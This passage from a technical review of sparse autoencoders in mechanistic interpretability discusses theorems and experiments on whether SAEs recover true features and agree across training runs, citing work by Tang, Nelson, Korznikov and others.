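When only a₁ is active, with strength s, the second and third latents each have activation s/√2, and the ReLU sets the first to zero. The decoder returns (s/√2)(w₂ + w₃), which equals s·a₁. The same holds for the other two features. Reconstruction is therefore perfect on every input with one active feature, yet no latent points within 54° of a feature. Adding a pair of opposite features in a fourth dimension puts the example in superposition without changing anything else.

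Inputs with two active features would distinguish the false solution from the true one, since the false solution turns a₁ + a₂ into a₁ + a₂ − a₃. But extreme sparsity makes those inputs negligible. A sparsity penalty would also help rule out the false solution, which needs two latents for each feature.

### Zero loss without the true features

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point more generally. It allows the encoder and decoder to have separate weights, and shows that an SAE with more latents than features can reach zero loss without learning any true feature.

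Their analysis also depends on extreme sparsity. It replaces the loss with a simpler one that counts only inputs with a single active feature. If each feature is active on a fraction q of inputs, the two losses differ by at most

m²q²C

where C is the largest squared reconstruction error. The theorem allows q up to 1/m, but there the bound equals C and is useless. Reducing it to 1% of C takes q = 0.1/m, which means that an average input has only a tenth of a feature active. SAEs typically use dozens of latents per token.

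Tang and colleagues show that the true dictionary's simplified loss is at most m²M² times the loss from always returning zero, where m is the number of features and M is the largest dot product between two of them. In their benchmark, m = 1,000 and M = 0.1, so the factor is 10,000. The bound is informative only when M is below 1/m, which is far smaller than the typical cosine between random directions in any realistic number of dimensions.

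Tang and colleagues also prove that training can stall. In their simplest example, two perpendicular features share one latent and a second latent never fires. The shared latent reconstructs each feature as the average of the two. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss. Shifting the two feature directions slightly doesn't remove this trap, because the best shared output is still their average. They describe many such traps but don't prove that gradient descent avoids them.

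### When two runs must agree

Nelson and colleagues take a different approach and ask when two training runs must find the same dictionary. Their Theorem 3.6 says that two SAEs agree approximately, up to the order and sign of their latents, under these conditions:

- Both reconstruct almost every activation with a small error.
- Take the latents active on either of two independently drawn inputs. Any combination of them with strengths z has a squared length between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times that of z.
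- No latent is tied to another. For any latents i and j, two inputs sometimes share i and nothing else, and sometimes i is active on one and j on the other, with no latent in common.
- The strengths vary enough within each set of active latents.

With everything else fixed, the disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero. While checking the proof in Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of the last condition was too weak and replaced it.

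The second condition covers only sets of latents that occur in the data, but the third ensures that any two latents appear in some such set. Every pair must therefore have a cosine between −δ and δ, so the whole dictionary must have coherence at most δ. An opposite pair requires δ = 1, which makes the condition empty, and a small perturbation barely lowers that value. Even for a random dictionary, δ is far from 0. A typical set of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions has a δ of about 0.75.

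The theorem can also guarantee that two runs agree on a dictionary the model doesn't use. In the additive dictionary for dogs and labradors, any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog", which violates the third condition. The absorbed dictionary makes the two latents mutually exclusive, so it can satisfy all four conditions even if the model uses the additive one.

In a separate theorem about codes, Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary with four directions in one plane, so that two different pairs of latents can produce the same activation. Two SAEs could share this dictionary and still disagree about which features are active. Perturbing the dictionary would remove this ambiguity, but only if the reconstruction error were smaller than the perturbation. On Pythia-160M, their SAEs had squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 on activations of length one, or errors of about 0.4 in length.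 With errors that large, a perturbation of size 0.1 would be too small to detect from any single activation, but a tensor method could detect it by averaging over many.

### Random dictionaries in practice

Experiments on random dictionaries test whether favourable geometry is enough for an SAE. Nelson and colleagues generated noiseless activations in 768 dimensions, each combining 40 of 4,096 random directions with positive and negative strengths. They trained several SAEs that differed only in their random seed, matched their columns, and averaged the absolute cosines between matched columns. They also measured code overlap, the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

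| SAE | Random dictionary: cosine | Random dictionary: code overlap | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed latents | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Signed latents and overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Same, with a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The standard TopK SAE did badly on the random dictionary, and changing the architecture brought agreement close to perfect. Replacing the random dictionary with a clustered one had a smaller effect, lowering the cosine from 0.935 to 0.804 with signed latents and from 0.999 to 0.932 with the five-step encoder.

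A shortage of latents probably explains part of TopK's failure. It had 4,096 and would need 8,192 to cover both signs of every direction.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed this problem by using only positive strengths. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with each feature independently active on 0.625% of inputs, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents rather than the number on each input, only 3 of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

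These data suit the tensor method because the features are independent and the smallest singular value of their tensor squares is about 0.20, by the earlier estimate for random dictionaries. The three failures therefore come from the SAEs, not from the features' geometry.

Korznikov and colleagues then made the feature frequencies as uneven as they tend to be in practice, from about three in a million to 6%. TopK's recovery dropped to 43% of the features, and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Uneven frequencies would also make rare features harder for a tensor method to recover, because a rare feature's fourth cumulant is roughly proportional to its frequency.

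How densely the features are packed also matters. In the benchmark of Tang and colleagues, with only 1.3 features per dimension, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs recovered about 85% of the features, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. So random feature directions alone aren't enough for a standard SAE to succeed. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE architecture has built-in assumptions about the geometry of concepts and misses concepts that violate them. The paper focuses on concepts that occupy different numbers of dimensions and concepts that no linear boundary can separate.

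### What a one-step encoder misses

In the random-dictionary experiment, Nelson and colleagues separated the encoder's errors from the dictionary's. They kept the dictionaries learned with signed latents and computed new codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts what the chosen latents already explain. Code overlap between runs rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were already good and the low overlap came from the encoder.

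As a rough calculation, suppose 40 features are active with strength one, and the encoder reads each latent along its own direction. The reading for an inactive latent is then the sum of 40 small random overlaps, which is typically about √(40/768), or 0.23. Across more than 4,000 inactive latents, the largest of these false readings is about 0.8, so the encoder will often select a latent that should be off instead of an active feature of strength 0.5.

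The five-step encoder corrects such mistakes by feeding its previous code back in:

ẑ(t) = σ(Sẑ(t−1) + W(x − b))

Here σ keeps the 40 entries largest in absolute value, and S is a learned matrix that can cancel the overlaps caused by latents already chosen. An ordinary SAE performs only the first step.

O'Neill and colleagues, in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), call the error this shortcut introduces the amortisation gap. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes, the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to find the best code for every activation. In related theoretical work, Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them, whereas sparse optimisation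 needs a nearly linear number. Ignoring constants, the linear map would need 1,600 dimensions for 40 active features, about twice as many as Pythia-160M has.

Perturbing the dictionary can't close this gap, because the false readings in the calculation already come from a random dictionary, whose directions have nearly the least total overlap possible.

On Pythia itself, the five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but also the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is optimisation. Matching pursuit didn't help on Pythia either, and with signed latents it lowered code overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. Evidently, an encoder can solve the problem on random dictionaries without solving it on real activations.

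### Seeds and frozen directions

Larger SAEs also depend heavily on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Chen, Sheen and colleagues found the same ordering in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This complicates the choice of architecture, because TopK was the best of the designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on synthetic data.

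Researchers disagree about whether TopK SAEs are stable, partly because they measure stability differently. According to Nelson and colleagues, Song and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that TopK SAEs are stable, judging by the cosines between matched columns. But an average cosine as high as 0.8 can coexist with many columns that have no good match and with codes that overlap by less than half.

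Good scores on standard tests don't show that the learned directions are right either. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose decoder columns had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

- 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance.
- 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a written description predicts when a latent fires.
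- 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a subject without changing others.

SAEs with frozen columns did clearly worse on explained variance (0.58) and on editing (0.57 to 0.62), but at one sparsity level they matched ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts with a single latent.

A column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still have a learned component of length 0.6. Since a random start in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, training can raise the column's cosine with that feature to about 0.6. The best match among 73,728 random columns would be about 0.09. These "nearly frozen" dictionaries can therefore contain a lot of learned structure. They resemble a smoothed dictionary, with a learned pattern of length up to 0.6 and a random part of length at least 0.8.

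The random part would be left over from initialisation and would contain no information about the model. Korznikov and colleagues built this test because they noticed that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their starting directions while the loss levels off. If so, some of the resemblance between trained and random dictionaries comes from the SAE's initialisation.

Agreement between seeds gives a rough idea of how large the run-specific part of a column could be. Suppose each column is the sum of a shared direction and a random part that differs between runs. The cosine between matched columns then equals the squared length of the shared part. For the TopK SAE on Pythia, the average cosine of 0.813 implies a shared part of length 0.90 and a run-specific part of length 0.43. The earlier estimates of private components in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, each made from a single SAE, were between about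 0.43 and 0.63. Run-specific error of this size could account for much of what looked like private components, although the models and SAEs are different and individual cosines vary a lot around the average.
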